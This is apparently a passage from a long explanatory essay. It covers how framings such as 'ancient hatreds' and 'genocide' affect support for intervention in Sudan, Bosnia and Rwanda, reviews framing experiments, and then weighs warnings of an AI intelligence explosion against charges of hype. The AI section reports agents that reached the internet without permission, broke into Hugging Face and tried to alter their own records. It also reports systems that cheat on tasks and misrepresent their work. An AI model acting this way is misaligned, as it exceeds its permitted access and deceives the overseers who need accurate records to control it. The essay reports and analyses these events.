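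Much of this was accurate. The war did begin as a struggle for control of the state, and neither commander had been elected. The army has bombed crowded markets and obstructed aid, and UN investigators have accused both forces of war crimes. The army also took part in attacks on civilians in Darfur in 2004, which makes it hard to present Burhan as their defender.

Describing the war as a feud between two men in Khartoum fit poorly with the violence in El Geneina, a city near the border with Chad. Between April and June 2023, the RSF and allied Arab militias hunted down Masalit there, including people trying to flee on foot. UN experts later cited an estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 people killed in the city that year. Masalit had been among the Janjaweed's victims twenty years earlier, and the feud cannot explain why they were targeted again.

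The American government moved in stages toward calling the violence genocide. In December 2023 Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, found that both the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) had committed war crimes, and that the RSF had also committed crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. On 7 January 2025 he determined that the RSF and its allies had committed genocide. The United States sanctioned Hemedti, the RSF's leader, and seven RSF-linked companies in the United Arab Emirates. Blinken stressed that both sides were responsible for the suffering and that neither was fit to govern. Nine days later the administration also sanctioned Burhan, the army's commander.

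The Biden administration had less than two weeks left in office when it declared in January 2025 that genocide had been committed in Sudan. The new administration froze most foreign aid that same month, and many of the volunteer kitchens feeding hungry people in Sudan had to close. American help for the victims therefore fell soon after the American government had called the crime against them genocide. The change of president explains this better than the use of the word does, but people who expect the word to bring more help would hardly have predicted it.

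The RSF began besieging El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur outside its control, in the spring of 2024. The Security Council demanded an end to the siege that June. In September the UN's fact-finding mission recommended a force to protect civilians, but in October António Guterres, the secretary-general, told the Council that the conditions for one did not exist. The next month Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting civilians. The RSF took the city on 26 October 2025. Its fighters killed people in their homes, on the roads out and reportedly in a maternity hospital, and some filmed themselves doing it. The UN human rights office has documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days. In February 2026 the fact-finding mission concluded that the attack bore the hallmarks of genocide against the Zaghawa and Fur.

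The fall of El Fasher was foreseeable. The RSF had besieged the city for well over a year, satellite images showed it building an earth wall around the city, and the genocide determination was more than nine months old. Outside governments responded mainly with condemnation and a renewed push for a truce, which the United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the Emirates had proposed in September. The RSF accepted the truce in November, after taking the city, and the army rejected its terms.

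The proposal reflects the two-sided account, and a truce would save lives if both armies kept to it. But describing the war as a fight between two generals also leaves out the countries that support them. In January 2024, UN experts reported that accusations of the Emirates sending arms to the RSF through Chad were credible. The Emirates denies sending them. Egypt has backed the army, and Iran and Turkey have supplied it with drones. In 2025 Sudan accused the Emirates of complicity in genocide before the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case because the Emirates had never accepted its jurisdiction over such disputes.

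Outsiders can do little about a quarrel between two Sudanese commanders except urge them to talk. But if the war depends on foreign weapons, other governments can put pressure on the suppliers without sending soldiers to Darfur. That would mean confronting rich and useful partners, one of which was helping to broker the truce.

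## Experiments on whether the description changes willingness to help

American secretaries of state called the violence in Darfur genocide in 2004 and again in 2025, but too much else was going on to isolate the effect of the word. Researchers can come much closer to isolating it in a survey experiment, by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same report and comparing their answers. Any difference too large to be chance must come from what the researchers changed. But the participants are usually students or other members of the public, often reading about an invented crisis, and no government acts on their answers.

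### Adding the word genocide

In October 2009, Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and Ethan Weinberg gave 300 Americans an invented news story about the Democratic Republic of Congo, formatted to look like an Associated Press report. They describe the experiment in OpenGlobalRights' *Naming crimes*. In the story, rebels who wanted more rights for their ethnic minority had killed 20 police officers, and the government had responded by cracking down on civilians. The Red Cross estimated that the government had killed 20,000 civilians in three months and warned that hundreds of thousands more could die.

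Half the participants read that a State Department spokesman and the UN Secretary-General had condemned the deliberate killing of civilians. The other half read that the two men had called it genocide. All participants then said whether they thought the violence should be called genocide.

| Answer | Without the word | With the word |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 26 percent | 41 percent |
| Probably | 51 percent | 39 percent |
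| Total | 77 percent | 80 percent |

Seeing the word "genocide" made participants more certain that it fitted, but changed few minds. The share answering "definitely" rose by 15 points, while the total share who thought the word fitted rose by only three, because more than three quarters of those who never saw it already thought so. Most participants also defined genocide more broadly than the UN commission on Darfur did. Over 70 percent agreed that the term applies when a government tries to kill large numbers of innocent civilians from a racial group to defeat a rebellion.

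Participants then judged both sides and several kinds of intervention on six-point scales. Those who had read the word genocide were slightly more willing to condemn the perpetrators and to support intervention, but the differences averaged 0.23 points and never exceeded 0.3. None was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily produce gaps of that size between groups this small. Even support for an inexpensive measure, such as freezing trade with Congo, showed no clear difference. Ratings from participants who read another version of the story, which compared the killing to the Holocaust, differed from ratings for the original by an average of only 0.14 points.

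These results count against the large effect that people on both sides of the argument over the word had expected, but they do not rule out a modest one. Valentino and Weinberg calculated that they had a 94 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a point. Under the usual statistical test, a study has that chance when the true difference is about 3.5 times the standard error, which measures how much a result varies by luck. The standard error was thus about 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.14 points, and the margin of error was about twice that, or 0.28. The observed difference of 0.23 is therefore compatible with a true effect anywhere from roughly zero to half a point. If the true effect were 0.23, a study of this size would fail to detect it more often than not.

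Both versions described a government killing civilians on purpose, and neither described ancient hatreds among Congo's peoples or equal guilt on both sides. Valentino and Weinberg therefore tested what the word "genocide" adds once readers know who is doing the killing. Critics of the coverage of Bosnia and Rwanda complained instead that readers often did not learn who was doing the killing, or learned it under a heading such as "Tribal Conflicts".

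A newer experiment comes slightly closer to testing that complaint. *The Public Opinion of Genocide*, a poster listed for a conference on 24 April 2026, describes a survey in which participants read about the same crisis under the name "genocide", "war crimes" or "war", the last of which could suggest two sides fighting each other. The listing gives the design but no results. Readers may again ignore the label if the rest of the text makes the violence clear, for example if all three versions describe soldiers shooting unarmed villagers.

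There is some evidence that people respond to facts about victims. For *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*, Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024) first surveyed 2,020 Americans six times about the war in Ukraine. People who said civilian casualties were the topic they heard about most in the news were a little more likely to approve of American support for Ukraine in the next survey, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, after allowing for their politics and their use of right-wing media. But people who already sympathised with Ukraine might have followed that news more closely. So in an experiment with 1,200 people, the researchers randomly gave some an illustrated article about Russian attacks on Ukrainian civilians and others an article about the war in general terms.

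In this and three further experiments, information about harm to civilians increased support for American involvement, apparently because it made people feel empathy. It did so only when the civilians belonged to an allied country, not an adversary. Bosnia and Rwanda were neither, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to them. But it suggests that a newspaper could have described the victims in detail and still left many readers unmoved if they felt no connection to the country.

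### Blaming the victims

The two-sided account spreads the blame, and people are less willing to help victims they blame. Zagefka, Noor and colleagues (2011) studied this in four stages in *Donating to disaster victims*. They started from the theory that people want to believe the world is just and so find innocent suffering disturbing. People can protect that belief by deciding that the victims brought the trouble on themselves, which is easier to believe about a war than about an earthquake.

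In the first study, 76 adults visiting British universities with prospective students read about a storm that had flooded a tropical island and left its people facing famine. In one version, well-built dams had failed because the storm was unusually strong. In the other, the dams were weak because officials had stolen some of the money for building them. Average willingness to donate, on a seven-point scale, was 5.31 in the first version and 4.55 in the second, although the islanders were equally innocent in both. But a sensible donor might worry that the same officials would steal the relief money too, and the researchers did not test this.

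The second study, in 2005, used real disasters. About half of the 219 British students answered questions about the Asian tsunami of December 2004, and the rest answered questions about Darfur. The Darfur version said that thousands had died "at the hand of a rival ethnic group" and did not mention Sudan's government. Students blamed the victims in Darfur more than the tsunami victims, and those who blamed victims more were less willing to give. But the two disasters differed in many other ways, including how much of each the students had seen on television.

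In the third study, Zagefka and colleagues gave 115 students a report on famine that named either drought or armed conflict as the main cause. The students received £3 in 50-pence coins for taking part and could put any of it in an envelope for the famine victims. On average they gave just over £2.

The researchers then tested a statistical model in which hearing that people caused the famine leads readers to blame the victims, which makes the victims seem less willing to help themselves, and readers then give less. The model fitted the students' answers and donations well. The researchers also tested a version with the later steps reversed, in case students had first decided how much to give and then found reasons for it. This version fitted considerably worse, which supports the original order, though a better fit can't prove which came first. Zagefka and her colleagues did not report the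 average donation in each group, so it is unclear how much the mention of conflict reduced donations.

In the fourth study, the researchers directly varied how much the villagers seemed to blame for the conflict. All 196 students read that rebels had destroyed several hundred villages in an African country. Some read that the villagers had supported another militia and taken part in the conflict, and others read that they had been impartial. Students gave an average of 2.79 coins (about £1.40) when the villagers had taken part and 3.47 coins (about £1.74) when they had been impartial. The article also described the villagers as either busy rebuilding or passive, which affected how willing students said they were to give but had no reliable effect on how much they gave.

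Experiments with random assignment therefore support both main steps in the explanation. In the third study, naming armed conflict as the cause led students to blame the victims more. In the fourth, blaming the victims reduced donations. Together, the two studies are the best experimental evidence that describing violence as two-sided could reduce help, because readers told that "they are all fighting each other" may treat villagers as combatants.

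The evidence has limits. The participants in the last three studies were British students, more than four fifths of them women. In the fourth study, the two versions also made different claims about what the villagers had done. Someone who gives less to people who joined a militia is responding to that information, and the choice may be reasonable if another group needs the money more. The studies also measured gifts to charity, which may not reflect views on military action. Governments sent a great deal of aid to Bosnia while describing the war in ways that spread the blame. Readers might give 34 pence less without changing their minds about air strikes, or give generously because they have ruled out any other response.

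### Whole stories and existing beliefs

In two experiments published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2006, Adam Berinsky and Donald Kinder had participants read news reports about the Kosovo crisis of 1999, in which NATO had intervened. They arranged some of the reports as a story that favoured American intervention and others as a story that counted against it. The arrangement affected what people remembered, how they connected the events, and what they thought the government should do.

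Berinsky and Kinder found an effect on policy opinions that Valentino and Weinberg did not, most likely because they changed a whole story rather than a single word. A word repeats a judgement that readers may have already made, but readers can learn from a story which events caused which and what to expect next. "Ancient hatreds" is more like a story, since it explains the killing and implies that it will continue whatever outsiders do. However, when an experiment changes a whole story, it is hard to know which part affected readers.

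People's response to a description also depends on their existing beliefs about foreign policy. In *The Media and Military Intervention*, Rousseau, Lux and Miodownik (2000) asked participants 45 questions about foreign policy. Several weeks later, participants saw a newspaper text or video that presented a possible military intervention as a matter of either security or humanitarian need. Strong realists, who think foreign policy should mainly serve national security and power, were much more likely to support the intervention when they saw the security version. Idealists, who give moral aims more weight, responded somewhat more to the humanitarian version. Neither group changed its mind when the presentation conflicted with its beliefs.

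If descriptions of Bosnia worked the same way, talk of centuries-old feuds would have mainly affected people who already doubted that outsiders could help. This would fit Patrick's observation that newspaper writers who opposed intervention used such language most. It could still have had a political effect by turning hesitant supporters of the government's caution into firm ones.

Rousseau and his colleagues also found that video had more influence than text, provided the pictures supported the commentary. This may be one reason footage of the Bosnian camps in August 1992 made such an impression. During the worst weeks in Rwanda, commentators had few pictures of the killing to explain.

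### What rival descriptions do

Most people who follow a real war hear several explanations of it. In *Sectarian Framing in the Syrian Civil War*, Corstange and York tested the effect of hearing competing explanations. In May and June 2015, their interviewers spoke to 2,000 Syrian refugees in Lebanon, of whom 39 percent supported Syria's government and 53 percent the rebels. The refugees were randomly assigned to eight groups. One group heard only that people had explained the conflict in different ways. Four groups also heard that many people described it in a particular way, which differed for each group: as a conflict between Sunnis and Alawis, between democracy and dictatorship, between religion and secularism, or between foreign forces fighting on Syrian soil. Sunnis are Syria's majority, and Alawis are the minority to which the president, Bashar al-Assad, belonged. The remaining three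 groups heard the sectarian description together with one of the other three.

Everyone then rated the importance of eight possible reasons for the fighting. Among people who had heard no examples, neither the government's supporters nor the rebels' rated sectarian differences near the top. For the government's supporters, sectarian differences, religion in politics and minority rights were the three least important reasons. The refugees did not generally see the war as Sunnis against Alawis, which is how foreigners often summarised it, unless somebody suggested that view.

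Government supporters who heard only the sectarian description rated sectarian differences as more important by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). That increase was about as large as the usual gap between government and rebel supporters on this question. Rebel supporters' answers did not reliably change. The other three descriptions had almost no effect on anyone, so people were not simply repeating what they had just heard.

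The effect disappeared when interviewers paired the sectarian description with the one about secularism or foreign forces. It fell by about a quarter when they paired it with the one about democracy, but government supporters were 39 percent of the 2,000 people interviewed, or only about a hundred in each of the eight groups, too few to be confident about a reduction that small. It made little difference whether interviewers attributed a description to "many people" or "a few people", so in this experiment a view attributed to a few people could cancel one attributed to many.

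This finding is somewhat encouraging for critics of 1990s reporting, since it suggests that a competing explanation can help even if most sources reject it. But the interviewers put both descriptions in one sentence, which newspapers seldom did. In the Reuters report from Kigali on 8 April 1994, for example, the signs of organised killing came well below the opening.

Corstange and York asked Syrians why other Syrians were fighting, not whether anyone wanted foreign help. After hearing the sectarian description alone, the government's supporters rated most of the possible reasons as more important, as if the fighting in general now mattered more to them. This result runs against the assumption that a sectarian description makes people give up. A description that discourages outsiders could therefore rally people inside the country, which may be why Bosnian Serb politicians and Rwanda's interim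 government talked so much about the threat from the other group.

The wider research on political framing fits this pattern. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined the results of 138 experiments and found that frames had medium-sized effects, on average, on people's political attitudes and emotions. The effects were small when participants saw competing frames, as people usually do outside a laboratory. Frames had a negligible effect on what people did.

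The last result doesn't necessarily conflict with the students' smaller donations to villagers whom they could blame. Those students had also learned something new about the villagers, but they could act on it at once by moving a few coins. Most people who change their minds about a foreign war can't act so easily. They can write to a politician or join a march, which takes more effort than answering a question.

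### What people weigh once they know who is killing whom

In *A Matter of Principle*, Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) gave every participant the same account of the violence. They asked 3,360 Americans about sending troops to Esor, an invented country whose government threatened a minority with ethnic cleansing. Each person considered ten versions of the mission, which varied at random in whether the minority wanted the intervention, how many minority members and bystanders would probably die, and how likely the mission was to succeed.

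All participants had read that a government was about to expel part of its own population, but their support for the mission still varied with all of these factors. The minority's consent raised support about as much as a good chance of success did, and expected civilian deaths had an even larger effect. Consent raised support even when participants expected the mission to cause no civilian deaths, so they seem to have valued consent for its own sake.

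The experiment also suggests how the ancient-hatreds account could reduce support without making anyone doubt that a massacre was taking place. Someone who thinks two peoples have always hated each other will probably expect an intervention to fail and kill many bystanders, and may doubt that anyone there wants foreign soldiers. Dill and colleagues varied these considerations, and each affected support. But their participants read the predictions directly, and nobody has used this design to show that a description of old hatreds would lead people to make them on their own.

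If people would be more willing to support a rescue they expected to succeed, the useful correction in 1993 might have been better information about the Bosnian Serb army's weaknesses. Calling the violence genocide conveys how serious the crime is, but readers can accept that description and still think a rescue would fail.

### From the public to the people who decide

All these experiments studied members of the public, who cannot decide to send troops. Dill and colleagues cite research showing that public opinion influences American decisions about intervention. That influence may be loose, however. Rousseau and colleagues describe a study of President Reagan's aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s, in which public opinion set broad limits and officials chose freely within them. Most Americans opposed the aid, and their opposition kept Reagan from expanding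 it as he wanted but did not end it.

If that is typical, a small change in average opinion will matter only when a government is already close to one of those limits. In May 1993, a quarter of a point more American support for lift and strike would not have changed the British and French position. It could have made Clinton a little less afraid of the political damage, but he would still have had to consider what voters might think if Americans were killed.

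Officials also respond to the public opinion they expect. Valentino and Weinberg's results suggest that the State Department officials who avoided the word genocide in 1993 and 1994 may have overestimated its effect on ordinary readers, although Americans in 2009 had lived through the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and may have been harder to persuade. A survey average is also a poor measure of the word's effect on activists. The Save Darfur campaign needed some thousands of people who would telephone Congress, rather than a change of opinion across half the country, and de Waal believed that using the word helped the campaign find those people.

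Descriptions probably affect officials less than they affect the public. Officials have more information, hear from people who disagree, and often have settled views about the use of force. They must also consider troops, allies and money.

Yet some officials have only one source. Security Council members who relied on the Secretariat's briefings in April 1994 were more like the Syrians who heard one description than those who heard two. Karel Kovanda's cable describing a clear genocide came four days after the Council had voted to cut the force, and evidence that competing descriptions weaken each other is less reassuring in such cases.

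### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments compares the ancient-hatreds account with the organised-killing account while keeping the facts the same, and none had officials as participants. A study that did both would be difficult but possible.

The participants could be serving or recently retired diplomats, military planners and legislators' advisers. Each would read a two-page briefing on an invented country. Every version would contain the same mixed evidence: an earlier massacre within living memory, a rebel army advancing from the border, militiamen checking identity cards at roadblocks, and a local governor dismissed just before the killing in his province. Only the heading and the analyst's one-paragraph assessment would differ. One group would read an assessment attributing the killing to long-standing mutual hatred, and a second would read one attributing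 it to leaders who were organising it. A third group would read both assessments, and a fourth would read neither.

The evidence has to be the same for every group, because if only one group learned about the roadblocks, the researchers could not tell whether the assessment or the extra fact had changed people's minds. Even with identical evidence, officials are right to give a professional analyst's judgement some weight, since it is also information. The version with no assessment would show how officials read the facts on their own.

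Researchers should ask officials about more than sending troops. They could ask whether officials would publicly name the leaders responsible, jam a radio station, keep peacekeepers who were already there, or insist on a ceasefire first. These were real choices in April 1994, and most needed few or no extra soldiers. Researchers could also ask officials to estimate how many troops a rescue would take and how likely it was to work. If those who had read about mutual hatred estimated twice as many troops as the others, that would support the suspicion that descriptions of Bosnia influenced the military estimates there.

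The researchers should vary the risk of helping separately from the description, for example by telling half of each group that the nearest airfield was secure and the other half that it was under fire. The description might matter only when helping carries little risk, or only when it is dangerous enough that people want a reason to refuse.

Finding enough participants would be the main obstacle. If officials' answers varied as much as those of Valentino and Weinberg's participants apparently did, researchers would need about 380 officials per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. Four groups would require more than 1,500 officials, even before dividing them by risk. Asking each person about several crises, as in the Esor experiment, would reduce the number, but experienced officials would soon notice what was changing. A smaller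 study could still detect the large effect that the strongest critics of Western policy in the 1990s believe in.

Another experiment could test whether people instead choose a description to suit the policy they want, which Philip Hammond thinks is more likely. Researchers would give officials the same briefing, with no assessment, then tell half of them that their government had decided to intervene and the other half that it had decided to stay out. Each official would draft a short public statement explaining the decision, then complete a confidential assessment for colleagues. If those defending inaction mentioned old feuds more often in their public statements, but the two groups' confidential assessments were similar, the feuds would look like an excuse. If the confidential assessments also differed, officials might be starting to believe what they had written.

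## Warnings of AI acceleration described as hype

Governments can also discount a warning about something that has not happened yet. In September 2026, a group of 22 researchers warned that companies building artificial intelligence might soon set off a burst of progress too fast for governments to manage. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Sceptics call such warnings hype. Like "ancient hatreds", the label implies both an explanation and a response. It implies that somebody is exaggerating, by mistake or to sell a product, and that drastic action is therefore unnecessary. This is good advice if the warning is exaggerated.

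### What the researchers fear

AI acceleration is the speeding up of AI progress, especially where AI systems do a growing share of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the extreme case, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less. Chan and colleagues fear that society would have too little time to adapt, that people could lose control of the systems, and that their owners could escape the usual checks on power.

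The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems that do more research. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved program almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

They estimate that this workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that AI models read and write). In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. They assume that systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's, and the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

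More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries run out. Economists often describe the balance with this equation:

growth in A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and E is the amount of research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

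Chan and colleagues take their values from earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress will be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace will take about five weeks.

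These numbers are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values includes cases where λ is smaller than β. If λ were 0.9, for instance, each doubling would take about 8 percent longer than the last. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. The calculation doesn't account for shortages of computing power and data, and it starts only once AI does all the research.

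Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close. For this they rely on Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who ask in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* when AI could keep accelerating progress without growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues first ask governments to gather information, including how much of their research the companies have automated. They also want governments to develop ways to slow automated research and to plan for its effects.

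### The case for calling it hype

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they do not expect AI to be trivial. But they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, without a single moment when it begins to improve itself.

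METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a chart of their estimated "time horizons", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and many people on social media reacted with alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, saw no need "(yet?)" to panic. He argued that succeeding half the time is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that Mythos was close to the existing trend on a broader index. He also cautioned against assuming that rapid growth will continue, since a baby may double its weight in four months but does not keep doubling it until college.

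The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that AI progress shows no sign of speeding up yet, according to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* In that summary, he argued that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short stretches of research. He expected each improvement in AI to produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and further acceleration to require exponentially more computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas added the economic argument that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before.

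These writers use "hype" to make different complaints. It can mean that AI systems are less capable than people say, that they are improving more slowly than people say, or that the people giving the warnings stand to profit from them. Any of these could be true without the others. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams similarly distinguishes where AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. He thinks it is wrong to dismiss people who expect explosive change as charlatans.

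### Whether the capability is overstated

The complaint about capability is weaker for software than it was. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems in 2023 could complete research tasks that take a person seconds, and the best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The figure is the company's own, and code is only part of research, but it is hard to attribute such a large change to marketing.

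The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that its median expert was probably underestimating AI progress substantially. The institute based this on benchmark results, which Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. They point out that an AI model's high score on the bar exam is very little evidence that it can practise law, because exams emphasise what language models do best.

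Marcus is still right about reliability. Chan and colleagues themselves report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Claims about the newest results also deserve caution. A mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's model Claude. Shortly afterward, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, announced that superintelligence "is arriving". Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported Wang's warning.

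The most vivid evidence of AI capability comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to work separately on tests of hacking skill. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 700 agents that joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

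The intrusion makes it hard to maintain that such systems are overrated as hackers, or that their developers can reliably contain them. But it is not evidence of acceleration, because the agents broke into a company's computers and did not build a better AI model. A single event also cannot show whether progress is speeding up. To find that out, testers would need to give the same task to successive models and record when the models began to succeed.

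### Whether the pace is overstated

The sceptics have a stronger case on pace. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate over the previous two years at 14 points a year. Progress therefore sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since, which supports Naam's view.

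AI may be contributing even if the index is steady. If discoveries are becoming harder to make, AI may be supplying the extra effort needed to keep the pace from falling. METR looked for such a contribution at Anthropic, using the company's private data. According to Noahpinion, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused an acceleration there in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it. But METR used Anthropic's own capability index, which outsiders cannot check.

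Anthropic also reports that the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The company used its own models to rate the work. Even if the ratings are right, the share doesn't directly measure speed. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI takes over 26 days' worth of it. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the project still takes 74 days, which is only 1.35 times as fast. If AI takes over 90 days' worth, the project takes 10 days. A rising share could therefore speed up research only slightly for some time and a great deal later. The example leaves out AI's help with the remaining work, so Anthropic's actual speed-up could be larger. In *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that AI could not yet design its own successor unaided and that this was not inevitable.

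METR's time horizons cannot settle the matter either. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks are contrived and that METR measured human performance on a very small, biased sample of its peers. Marcus's complaint about the 50 percent success standard is less relevant to the pace of improvement, since he notes that the 80 percent curve has the same general shape, only lower. Models may therefore be much less useful than their time horizons suggest and still be improving just as fast.

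Forecasts based on the chart also depend heavily on the doubling time. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend to suggest that AI could complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, different doubling times give very different results for June 2028:

| Doubling time | Basis | Length of task in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's data for the earlier years | About 6 working weeks |
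| 4 months | Anthropic's estimate | About 10 working months |
| 3 months | METR's data since 2024 | About 4 working years |

Even a rise from 16 hours to six weeks would be large, but it would leave governments much more time than a rise to four years. The trend could also stop, as Marcus expects most exponential trends to do.

The most extreme forecasts, in which progress approaches infinity by a fixed date, also face a mathematical difficulty. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that the time each round of the feedback loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Long training runs currently take three months or more. Companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how far that can go. Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical, so progress could still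 be dangerously fast even if the most extreme forecasts are wrong.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, does not find a smooth trend reassuring. By his account, AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the great open problems in mathematics. He thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics to change as abruptly. The similarity is only partial, because a mathematician can check a proof without running an expensive experiment. Still, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has committed to a date early enough that any error should become clear fairly soon. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives the subtitle of the group's November update as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

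### Whether the speakers profit

Some of the people giving the warning do stand to gain, since investors may want a share in a company whose product could transform the world. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that when companies present AI as unstoppable, questions about evidence and cost start to sound like resistance to progress. The companies can then offer themselves as indispensable advisers on their own regulation. The column's example is the Y2K computer bug, which some people expected to cause an apocalypse. But the example also supports the people giving the warning, since the column concedes that programmers had to do substantial repair work.

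Profit explains some of the warnings better than others. In August 2026, leading figures in the industry were saying that machines had begun to speed up their own development, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). They were describing their own products. But only four of the 22 researchers behind the September warning list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation. That same month Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, warned of a "meaningful risk" that people could irreversibly lose control of it very soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he was also joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. He was therefore no longer an outsider, but a sales motive seems less likely in his case because the warning went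 against his reputation for calm.

A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't settle whether it is true. The RPF had an obvious interest in calling the killing in Rwanda genocide, and it was right. The reporting and outside auditing that Chan and colleagues want would let others check the companies' claims. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the heads of AI companies may have selfish reasons for wanting to slow AI down, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

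### What the sceptics recommend

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Under their proposals, experts would use AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers did. Rewards for reporting software flaws would cover more than technology companies' products. Suppliers would screen synthetic biology orders more carefully.

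Narayanan and Kapoor are much warier of restricting which AI models companies may release. Such rules limit people who have done no harm, often before anyone has shown that harm will happen. Governments may also impose these rules by decree. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. The restrictions were eventually lifted, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also think that controls on AI would provide little extra time, since rivals can match the best models within months.

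Resilience is the right response if AI continues to advance at roughly its present pace. Much of the spending on it would also help against human hackers and natural epidemics, so little would be wasted if the warnings proved wrong. In that case, emergency powers over research could do lasting damage for no benefit.

The argument weakens if progress speeds up sharply. If a year's progress took five weeks, a three-month head start would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace, so a delay that looks trivial now could become very useful. Some defences also can't keep up. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

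The slow spread of AI through the economy also offers little protection against acceleration inside AI companies. A hospital has to change how its staff work before it gains much from AI, but AI companies are already using their systems to do their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the speed of invention matters less than it seems, because the risks come mainly from deployment. The Hugging Face intrusion is a problem for this view, since the agents did the damage while OpenAI was testing them. Giving agents a way to reach other companies' computers could count as deployment, but then rules about deployment would have to apply inside the laboratory too.

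The two camps agree on more than the word "hype" suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures both camps support, and their original essay made reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy. A minister who accepts their view therefore still has good reason to ask companies how much of their research AI does, and would go against the sceptics' advice by using "hype" as a reason not to ask.

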